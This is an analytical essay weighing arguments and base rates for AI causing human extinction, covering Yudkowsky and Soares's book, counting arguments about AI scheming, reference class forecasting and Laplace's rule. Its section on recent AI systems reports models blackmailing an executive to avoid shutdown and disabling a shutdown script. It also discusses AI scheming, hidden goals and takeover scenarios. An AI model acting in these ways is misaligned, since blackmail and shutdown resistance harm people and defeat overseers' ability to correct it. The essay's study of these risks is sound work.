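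We can predict that a lottery ticket won't win the jackpot, even though there is only one draw and so no average to rely on. Almost every possible combination loses, and in the American Powerball lottery a ticket's chance of winning the jackpot is about one in 292 million. Counting combinations gives the right odds because the organisers have built a machine that makes every combination equally likely.

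Other endings are predictable because something steers towards them. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will turn on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This kind of prediction requires knowing what outcome the system steers towards and that it is powerful enough to reach it despite the obstacles.

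Chess meets both requirements unusually well. The rules fix the goal, and thousands of recorded games show how strong the players are. The result of Kasparov against Mr. G is still harder to predict than it looks, because games between grandmasters often end in draws. Stockfish against an ordinary player is much easier to predict. We can also reasonably predict that the friend will reach the airport, because he has said where he is going and people drive to airports every day, though a closed road could stop him.

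Chess also has rules that fix which moves are possible. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence would act in the real world, where nobody has a complete list of the possible actions.

Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity, so any judgement about its power has to come from theory and from comparisons with other contests. A bigger problem is its goal, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict. They compare this to aliens trying to foresee, millions of years ago, that humans would invent ice cream. AI is quite unlike Kasparov in this respect, because we know he is trying to win at chess. We can predict that a very capable system will get what it wants, but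 this doesn't tell us what the world will look like afterwards.

Predicting where a highly capable AI will end up is like riding with an expert driver whose destination you don't know. You can be confident that the driver will get there. If the driver chose the destination without regard to you, you can also be fairly confident that it isn't the airport you want to reach. But taxi drivers regularly take passengers to the airport, because their pay depends on going where they are asked to go. A large part of the dispute is whether training directs AI toward what people want as reliably as fares direct taxi drivers.

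### The argument in four premises

The case for catastrophe fills the gap left by the unknown goal with a claim about goals in general. It has four premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals will not be the ones its makers intended.
3. Most of the goals it might have instead leave no place for humans.
4. It will be powerful enough to get its way.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by saying that superintelligence is physically possible, that companies are trying to build it, and that AI can help with the research.

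For the second, they say that engineers grow AI systems rather than crafting them. A training program adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell what the system's goals are by looking at those numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one of the book's examples, a chatbot called Mink whose makers train it to keep users engaged. If Mink became superintelligent, it might prefer synthetic chat partners to human ones, much as evolution gave people a sex drive and they invented contraception.

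The third premise relies mainly on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same few things are useful for almost any goal. Energy, materials and freedom from interference will probably help an AI whatever its goal is, and humans use energy and materials and could interfere. This is a good way to make predictions without knowing the goal. In an example from LessWrong, people who found an alien machine could work out that its superconducting cables carried electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. But the argument is much stronger for an AI whose goal is always to get more of something than for one whose goals are modest or include some restraint.

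The argument for the fourth premise is that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes, and invent weapons that nobody had thought possible. Another part of the argument is that people can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one strong enough to do so.

The book's title is conditional, so it doesn't depend on the first premise. Astral Codex Ten describes the authors' institute as cagey about its probability of AI wiping out humanity but puts it around 95% to 99%. For three premises to give a combined probability of 95%, each needs a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it. At 80% each, the combined probability is about 51%.

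Yudkowsky has gone further than the title. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That forecast also depends on the first premise, and each of the four premises would need a probability of about 99.9%. Yudkowsky would therefore have to be nearly certain that governments won't stop AI companies in time, which looks like a hard call. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, he and Soares write that humanity is able to halt AI development. Quirk compares them with people who expected a nuclear war to destroy everything within decades, and says those people were right about the danger but wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die.

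### Counting possible goals

*Are you just pessimistic?* summarises the second and third premises by saying that current methods give people very little control over where an AI steers the future, that it could go in many directions, and that "most directions aren't good." It illustrates this with a forecast that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. This outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless powerful forces are steering towards it, however many stories someone could write that end this way.

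That is right about the whales, but nobody is trying to produce them, whereas AI companies are trying to produce systems that people can live with. An aeroplane landing on a runway is also a very specific outcome, and it happens all day because pilots steer towards it. So the whale example shows only that a good outcome requires control, and the dispute is over whether engineers have enough. The difficulty also depends on how specific the outcome needs to be. If even a slight regard for people would make a superintelligence spare them, many more outcomes would be acceptable than if it needed a perfect copy of human values, but the authors expect it not to care about us even a little.

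Arguments of this form are called counting arguments, and one objection to them is that they misuse the principle of indifference. Belrose and Pope (2024) raise this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply it to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims until it can get away with pursuing its own. Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things equal.

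Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits by giving it 992 sums with their answers. Such networks learn to add, but by the logic of counting, training should almost always produce a useless network. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible totals. A network could get all 992 examples right and give any answers to the other 99,999,008 questions. The number of ways to do this has more than 430 million digits, and in nearly all of them the network is useless at new sums.

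Useless networks exist and aren't hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else, and found that these networks were often close to the good ones. Ordinary training somehow avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw, and that we can treat the faces of a die as equally likely only because people make dice that way. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

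The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered in the comments that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. Training sets the numbers inside a network, and many more settings of those numbers produce a simple rule, such as addition, than produce any particular set of arbitrary answers. If you count settings, you correctly predict that the network will learn to add. Byrnes thinks counting settings still gives a worrying result for goals. An AI clever enough to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so those answers would not favour the intended goal over others. He concedes that the argument has almost no force if there are other reasons to think AIs won't scheme.

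Another commenter replied with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange goals would have fitted the new levels too. Byrnes answers that scheming was far beyond that AI. The experiment therefore shows that training can correct a simple system's goal, but it doesn't show whether the same would work on a system that understood it was in training.

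*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) doubts that there is any correct way to count goals. It cites a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand that works like van Fraassen's cube factory. The chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is one third, one half or one quarter, depending on how one picks the line. The paper is therefore very skeptical of anyone who is certain about what future AIs will want, including optimists.

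One commenter objected that human-friendly goals are a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting, unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The author replied that, of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction produce one with legs. Yet evolution produces legs again and again because they are useful. Training also builds in a lot of specific information, from trillions of words of human writing and from people's judgements of the AI's answers. We need to know whether training selects for sparing humanity as reliably as evolution selects for legs.

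Yudkowsky has used indifference to get startling forecasts before. LessWrong's term for such a forecast is "antiprediction", a confident statement that sounds surprising but comes only from spreading probability evenly over a wide range. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he argued that an AI which rapidly improved itself would probably take less than a week or more than a century, because the range between them is fairly narrow on a scale that starts at the shortest meaningful length of time. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. Here too the result depends on the choice of scale. If a process could take anything from a nanosecond to a hundred years, the chance that it takes less than one year is 1% if every year is equally likely, but about 89% if each tenfold range of times is equally likely.

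The objection defeats any argument that goes straight from the number of bad goals to a high probability of getting one. We can calculate lottery odds by counting combinations because we know the machine is fair, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how likely training is to produce each goal. The same ignorance is also a problem for Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate. If an argument for scheming fails, the probability of scheming is whatever the remaining evidence supports. They do offer some evidence against it. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that nobody is watching. That is a reason to lower the estimate, but they spend only a few sentences on it, and 0.1% is a very confident forecast.

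### Reviewers on the book's confidence

Several reviewers agreed that superintelligence is dangerous but thought Yudkowsky and Soares were much too sure of the outcome. Quirk felt that the comparison with physics implied a "natural law" level of confidence that the rest of the book didn't justify. He agreed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but was less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it wouldn't serve its creators. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and never present a theory that data could refute. If so, their prediction is seriously different from one about the lottery, whose odds anyone can check against thousands of past tickets.

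Kraus argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence the intended goals, whether one with the wrong goals would win, and what will happen before anyone builds it. On the first question, he points out that no engineer oversaw human evolution, whereas AI developers can stop training, run clever tests and make changes. They might also use AI to help with safety research. The book argues that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too smart and dangerous to trust, and the supplement adds that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out AIs that are capable enough to contribute useful insights and still safe enough to use.

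On the second question, he notes that intelligence is not the same as power. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes in the story, for instance by guarding an AI's files better or by having cheaper AIs read all its messages. On the third, he calls the story's lack of meaningful AI regulation unrealistic, and Europe's AI Act was already law when the book came out. He also expects visible accidents and public alarm long before superintelligence. The authors respond in the supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says assessing that claim would take a book of its own. The claim is also a general forecast about politics, where easy calls are rare.

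Kraus and Alexander, who wrote the review on Astral Codex Ten, question whether AI will go from harmless to deadly in a single jump. In that review, Alexander puts the probability of catastrophe below 25%. In the book's story, Sable suddenly becomes dangerous because its makers found a new way for it to think on many chips at once. Alexander calls this an extra assumption that moves the story away from gradual progress, which would give people time to notice problems, and towards what the authors already expected.

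The authors answer that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Kraus reports that they compare relying on the earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. This is a good point even if AI improves smoothly, since some AI will still be the first that could kill everyone. But if progress is smooth, people will have tested a slightly weaker system the month before, and what they learned from it will probably still be mostly true. The Mars comparison is strongest if the dangerous AI differs greatly from earlier systems, which the reviewers doubt.

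In *Are you just pessimistic?* Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that they are gloomy by temperament. They say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, biotechnology and many other technologies, and less worried about nuclear war. This is some evidence that they aren't pessimists about everything, though it doesn't show that they are right about AI. They add that a reader who can only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response, so their case for that policy depends much less on extinction being easy to predict.

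### LeCun and the countermeasures that always appear

Optimists can also predict an ending without predicting the path. They say that nobody knows what problems AI will cause or how people will solve them, but that societies adapt and always find countermeasures. *Why They Disagree* sets out the premises of a version LeCun gave in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun argues that an AI used to manipulate people will have to get past their personal AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will work like spam filters. He also argues that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Throughout history, he says, new technologies have led to countermeasures in a continuing game of cat and mouse.

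The ending is easy to predict without knowing the path only if failures average out or someone has the power to avoid them. Averaging works well for spam because there are millions of separate attacks, each does limited harm, and engineers learn from the ones that succeed. It works less well if billions of copies of the same AI model are in use, because a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them.

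The steering version has an advantage over the case for catastrophe, because we know that people want to survive. But when two sides steer towards incompatible endings, knowing one side's goal doesn't tell us who will prevail. Mr. G wants to win too, and he still loses to Kasparov. LeCun's answer is to give the defenders AIs as smart as the attackers'. This is a good argument if those AIs have the intended goals, but otherwise they are part of the threat, so his argument depends on the second premise of the case for catastrophe being false.

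His historical record consists of failures that left people alive to respond. Some responses were very slow. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Humanity could take that long because lead poisoned people without wiping them out. Yampolskiy objects, in the same comparison, that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity but get no second chance after extinction. *Why They Disagree* finds that he and LeCun agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether its failures will be recoverable.

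Human history can't include an extinction that people recovered from, so LeCun needs evidence about problems that engineers had to solve on the first try. The book's comparison with space probes provides some mixed evidence. The Soviet Union's Mars 2 lander crashed in 1971. NASA's Viking 1 landed safely in 1976, on the agency's first attempt to land on Mars. Its engineers understood the physics and had tested its parts on Earth. A problem that allows one attempt is harder than one that allows many, but people sometimes succeed. This counts against treating either survival or extinction as an easy call, unless we know much more about how well engineers will understand a superintelligence by the time they build one. Yudkowsky and Soares's more modest claim holds up well here. As Quirk quotes them, even a reader who can't judge their argument should see that "it's not an easy call that everything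 is going to be fine."

### Evidence from recent AI systems

Evidence about how models behave matters mainly for the second premise, that an AI won't have the goals its developers intended. It has little bearing on the first, because whether anyone builds a superintelligence depends on what AI can do. Kraus mentions that chatbots have occasionally encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, which nobody trained them to do. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which sixteen models from several companies worked as email agents at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, even though Anthropic had trained it to be helpful and harmless.

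Such results don't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. In other tests in 2025, models disabled a script that was about to shut them down so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models stopped interfering once the instructions plainly said that allowing the shutdown took priority. This looks more like confusion about conflicting orders than a wish to survive. It is also the sort of mistake that developers can find and correct while a model is weak, which supports Kraus's view of training. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they expect a weak model to behave well, and that they worry about what it will want once it has more options.

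There is very little evidence on the third premise, that most unintended goals leave no place for humans. Most of the misbehaviour seen in models so far, including blackmail, is familiar from people, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. This is a weak reason to doubt that unintended goals will be as alien as the book expects. It isn't very reassuring, since many human goals have been deadly to other people.

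The fourth premise, that a superintelligence would have the power to get its way, also depends more on its abilities than on its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to speed up its research by relying on computer simulations and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time but doubts that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

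## Choosing a reference class

Arguments about an AI's goals and powers rest mostly on theory, so people on both sides also use past cases to estimate the risk. The estimate depends on which cases they count. Alexander got about 0% by counting past inventions and about 100% by counting successor species.

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example of how this can happen. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be accurate. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so he should stay at home according to the first statistic but go to Madeira according to the second.

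Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, points out that an event's probability can change with how we classify it. Many philosophers had considered this a fatal flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency of an outcome in some class. Hájek argues that the main rival theories have the same problem, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies this to medicine, where a doctor who treats a patient's risk as a credence still needs to know which objective facts should shape it. Alexander's 33% is also a credence, and he still had to decide which parts of the past were relevant to it.

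The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For John Smith, that might be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. But narrowing a class leaves fewer cases in it. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), David Manheim looks for a class that would help predict how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82, but his brother died at 46. Manheim ends up with dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was killed by rebels, a class whose only member is Kim. No one has built a superintelligence yet, so the narrowest class for superintelligence is empty.

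*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is a real problem and recommends choosing whichever method is well calibrated on the cases you care about. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on statistics for women with the same genetic mutation. A different reference class would have given a different figure, but the doctors' figure was still useful if about 87% of such women develop the disease. This approach works well for doctors and insurers, who see thousands of cases. But the paper concedes that calibration is much harder to hope for with a handful of grave events, and an AI catastrophe would be extremely grave and rare.

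### Where "reference class tennis" comes from

The habit of settling arguments with a reference class grew out of research on planning. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. Psychologists call predicting from past cases the outside view and predicting from the details of the case at hand the inside view, and for essays the outside view is clearly more accurate.

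People soon applied the method to cases very different from essays. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from 2005, one contributor suggested collecting every case in which someone predicted a supposedly unprecedented event and checking how often those events happened. Another replied that if the right class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'".

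The name for these disputes, "reference class tennis", seems to date from November 2009. In the discussion of *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user taw (2009) argued that even a fairly bad reference class is more reliable than the best inside view people can realistically take. Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning the case to its own preferred category. *Inside outside view*, an overview of the argument, gives the example of one person comparing the internet to agriculture and another comparing it to television, until neither has anything left to say except "I'm taking my reference class and going home!"

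Yudkowsky's 2010 essay describes a disagreement over which reference class to use. Earlier, taw had dismissed a technological singularity by grouping it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with past accelerations in growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of design by humans, after which the past was a very poor guide to what followed. Whoever turned out to be right could claim afterwards that their class had been the obvious choice.

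He preferred to reason about what would cause a given outcome. Hanson replied in the comments that he had done plenty of causal reasoning too, and that causal arguments rely on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", which also need a track record. This objection seems fair, because a theory can be chosen as badly as a reference class.

Yudkowsky also proposed a useful test. The outside view works when the new case differs from the old cases no more than they differ from one another. A student's next essay easily passes this test, but AI fails it for every reference class that people use.

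### Inventions and bursts of growth

Alexander's list of about a hundred harmless inventions since agriculture is the simplest of these classes. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses a narrower one, the great technological advances of the past two hundred years. ITIF finds it reassuring that these advances did not cause widespread job losses, social instability or a loss of human worth, but adds that the record is "much less reassuring" if AI really is a technology like no other. ITIF argues that AI is not such a technology, so its position is consistent. It would be selective to call AI unprecedented when rejecting a forecast of doom and then cite the printing press as a reason for calm.

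The main weakness of the class is that most inventions, such as spectacles, could not have ended humanity however badly people used them. A commenter under taw's post illustrated the difficulty of choosing a class with a bear, which is both a land mammal, a mostly harmless class, and a carnivorous predator, a mostly dangerous one. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so that class is even safer. If we count only inventions that could plausibly kill most people, we are left with about eighty years of history and with nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered pathogens, none of which have goals of their own.

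Hanson counts changes in the speed of growth instead of individual inventions. According to the figures Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, the economy's doubling time has fallen from 58 years to about 15. Hanson extrapolates to a next stage in which the economy doubles every week or two.

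This class yields a growth rate rather than a probability of catastrophe, and even that estimate is imprecise. The three earlier jumps were roughly 150-fold, 270-fold and, measured to the present, 57-fold. Dividing today's doubling time of fifteen years by those factors gives a new doubling time of about three weeks to three months. An optimist can add that the Industrial Revolution left most people far better off in the end. But the class has only four members, and one of them, the arrival of humans, was arguably bad for other species.

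### Successor species

Alexander offered his dozen successions mainly to show that someone could answer the optimists with an opposing reference class. His claim that each new species wiped out the one before it fits poorly with the palaeoanthropological evidence.

*Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) gives published fossil dates in which *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* overlap for about 160,000 years. Fossils rarely preserve the first or last members of a species, and correcting for this lengthens the overlap to roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million years. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* puts some of the last known *Homo erectus*, on Java, at 108,000 to 117,000 years ago, when our own species had already existed for roughly 200,000 years.

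Van Holstein and Foley also found that species of *Homo* died out at a lower rate when more of them were alive. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that crowding and competition drive species to extinction. The last few disappearances, when hardly any species remained, may explain part of the result. Their table lists only seven species of *Homo*, some of them side branches, so a dozen successions is a high estimate.

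The Neanderthals are the best example for Alexander's side, although they were our cousins rather than our ancestors. They vanished about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading across Eurasia, and nobody is sure why. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) groups the proposed explanations into small and isolated populations, environmental change, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding. In the paper's model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities, which replaces nearly all the Neanderthal genes over 10,000 to 30,000 years, even though neither species has any advantage except numbers. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation* notes that some of those genes persist in people today. But the modern humans who reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago probably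 died out, according to Amadei and colleagues.

Even so, every other human species is extinct. How worrying that is depends on the period considered, because more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, most of them for reasons other than a more intelligent rival. The long coexistence is also less reassuring in the case of AI, because Neanderthals left descendants by having children with modern humans, and people can't do that with software. On the other hand, no earlier species designed its successor or influenced what it wanted.

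### Other animals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose future now depends on what people decide. We can put a number on this comparison too. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900, just under 2% of the 29,400 species in the study. At the background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species a century, fewer than nine would have been lost.

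Sharing a planet with a far more intelligent species has greatly raised the extinction rate, but about 98% of vertebrate species have survived so far. This doesn't justify putting the risk of catastrophe at 2%, because catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of control. Gorillas are alive, but they have no influence over the laws that protect them or the mines that destroy their forests. If we count loss of control as well as extinction, the base rate for the same wild animals over the same history rises from about 2% to close to 100%.

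### Failed predictions of doom

Other people use past predictions as the reference class. taw's examples include Paul Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation, Matt Simmons's about oil, and many feared shortages, including those of water, phosphorus, guano and whale oil. Almost none of them led to the predicted collapse, which suggests a success rate near zero.

A commenter objected that these forecasts were prominent in the media but were never the consensus of scientists. A forecast also shouldn't count as a failure just because the predicted disaster didn't happen. In the 1970s chemists correctly warned that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, and the disaster didn't happen because governments later agreed to phase the gases out.

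Failed prophecies of doom count most heavily against people who are sure of doom. If someone gives twenty disasters a 5% chance each and nineteen of them don't happen, the forecasts were well calibrated. The failed prophecies are therefore a good reason to doubt Yampolskiy's 99.99% but a poor reason to doubt the 5% that was the median answer of one group of AI researchers.

### Natural extinction and survivorship

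*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the number of years humanity has survived to limit how high the natural extinction risk could be. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk μ each year, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been only about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

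Using 0.01% as the base rate for AI would be a mistake. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and that our ancestors' survival offers no such guarantee about new technologies. They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) also cites Baum's caution that the estimate doesn't allow for natural threats interacting with the weak points of modern civilisation.

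Counts like these also have a survivorship problem. If an invention had ended humanity, nobody would be here to list it, so no list will include one, whether past inventions were safe or people were just lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out how much this could distort their own figures. A species can date its fossils only if it survives long enough to develop science. If science can arise by chance at any time, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two. Under a high extinction rate, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, so our long past is evidence against a high rate. The distortion becomes severe only if science always takes about the same length of time, since every species able to ask the question would then have survived that long whatever the risk. The researchers find this implausible because some people in Africa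 were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

The list of inventions is much closer to the severe case. Nobody could argue about superintelligence without first having writing, electricity, computers and many of the other inventions on the list. Anyone able to have the argument will therefore have survived them, however dangerous they were. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, because our survival was still more likely if the inventions were safe.

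Smaller disasters are more informative, since they leave witnesses. taw argued that if nuclear war had a real chance of destroying humanity, we should expect limited nuclear wars that kill millions of people every few years, and there haven't been any. Similarly, if inventions had often come close to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have killed a third of us. This is good evidence about technologies whose accidents come in all sizes, but much weaker evidence about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

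### Turning the counts into a probability

Even after a hundred harmless inventions, the next one could be deadly. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which gives a less extreme estimate than the observed frequency. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next trial.

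The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance p, that the trials are independent once p is fixed, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone saw the results. If the outcome has never happened, the probability of that record is (1 − p)^n. Averaging p with these weights gives

∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. A hundred harmless inventions therefore give 1/102, or about 1%. If we accept Alexander's count of twelve replacements in twelve successions, the rule gives 13/14, or about 93%.

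Someone who isn't sure which class is the better guide to superintelligence can give each class a weight and average the two results.

| Weight on inventions | Weight on successor species | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 0% | 100% | 93% |

Moving one percentage point of weight from the inventions to the successor species adds almost a percentage point of risk. Someone who is 99% sure that AI belongs with the inventions gets about half of their 2% risk estimate from the remaining 1%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the weights, and neither count of past cases provides them.

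The two starting figures also depend on debatable assumptions. A plough and a hydrogen bomb don't have the same chance of ending humanity, though the calculation assumes they do. Treating every value of p as equally likely is the principle of indifference again, and another common starting assumption gives 0.5% and 96%. Splitting the inventions more finely and counting a thousand of them lowers the figure for inventions to 0.1%. If the fossil evidence persuaded us that only three of the twelve successors had wiped out their predecessors, the 93% would fall to 4/14, or 29%, and the 90-to-10 mixture from 10% to about 4%.

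Laplace knew that his rule left out knowledge of causes. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he used it to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. But he added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what causes day and night.

### Ways to discipline the choice

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecasting project, proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He had heard them use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about one use in five involved a reference class. He thought the other practices had gained prestige from experiments that hadn't tested them, and he asked people to name the method they were using.

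This would help in arguments over AI. Someone who says that the outside view counts against catastrophe might mean that past inventions were harmless, that most experts doubt it will happen, or that the idea sounds mad, and each claim needs a different reply. Some readers thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Yudkowsky expected people to keep doing the same thing and call it "reference class forecasting".

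Manheim, himself a superforecaster, recommends using several classes. He points out that a class always comes from some model of the world. A demographer will compare Kim Jong Un with other men of his age, while a political scientist will compare him with other dictators, and both comparisons are useful. This doesn't settle how to choose among the classes, a problem one reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve. Another reader thought the question was how much weight to give each class, and doubted that there was a well-defined set of classes to weigh. Manheim answered that weights were better than nothing but that the real solution was a good model. For share prices, he had used the probabilities implied by the options market, and he easily beat forecasters who built their own models from past prices. There is no comparable market for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to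 collect the winnings.

Some checks can catch a rigged choice. Ideally, a forecaster would name the class before seeing what number it gives, as medical researchers register a trial before they see the data. Forecasters can't do that with inventions and extinct species, because everyone already knows how those counts come out, but they can still ask whether they would accept the class if it had given the opposite answer. Commenting on taw's post, Hanson suggested a more ambitious check, which was to collect many old disputes, record what each style of reasoning had predicted, and see which style did best.

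The most useful check is to ask for a causal reason why AI would resemble the past cases. Past inventions may have been survivable because each did limited damage and people had time to correct their mistakes. In that case, the record is reassuring only if people will also be able to correct their mistakes with AI. If earlier human species disappeared because a stronger competitor took their food and land, their record is worrying only if AI will want what we need and be able to take it. Both comparisons therefore depend on claims about AI's goals and powers. A reference class can show which of those claims matter, but we still have to argue for them.

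The base rates still put weak limits on both sides. With the counts in the table, no choice of weights gives a probability below 1% or above 93%. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million needs further evidence that AI is safer than a typical invention, and somebody who puts it at 99.99% needs further evidence that it is deadlier than even Alexander's version of human evolution. Both also have to apply the same standard of similarity to both classes. A pessimist who rejects the inventions because AI is too different from a plough should explain why it is similar enough to *Homo erectus*. An optimist who agrees with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI catastrophe has no reference class can't keep citing the hundred harmless inventions.

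## Rejecting risk estimates as a basis for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, don't think a better reference class would help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that all the probabilities people cite for human extinction from AI are essentially guesses, and that governments shouldn't use them to justify restricting AI.

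This claim is narrower than Cowen's. They oppose governments acting on forecasts of AI risk, but are happy for academics and companies to make them. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they say they largely agree with Alexander's defence of the practice. A government owes people an explanation for a law because they can't ignore it, as they could the odds someone publishes on a horse race.

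### Three ways to arrive at a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Induction works well for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer counts. It works less well for politics, though Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, belonged to wider classes of events such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but they think induction works far less well for human extinction from AI than for any of these cases. In their view, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

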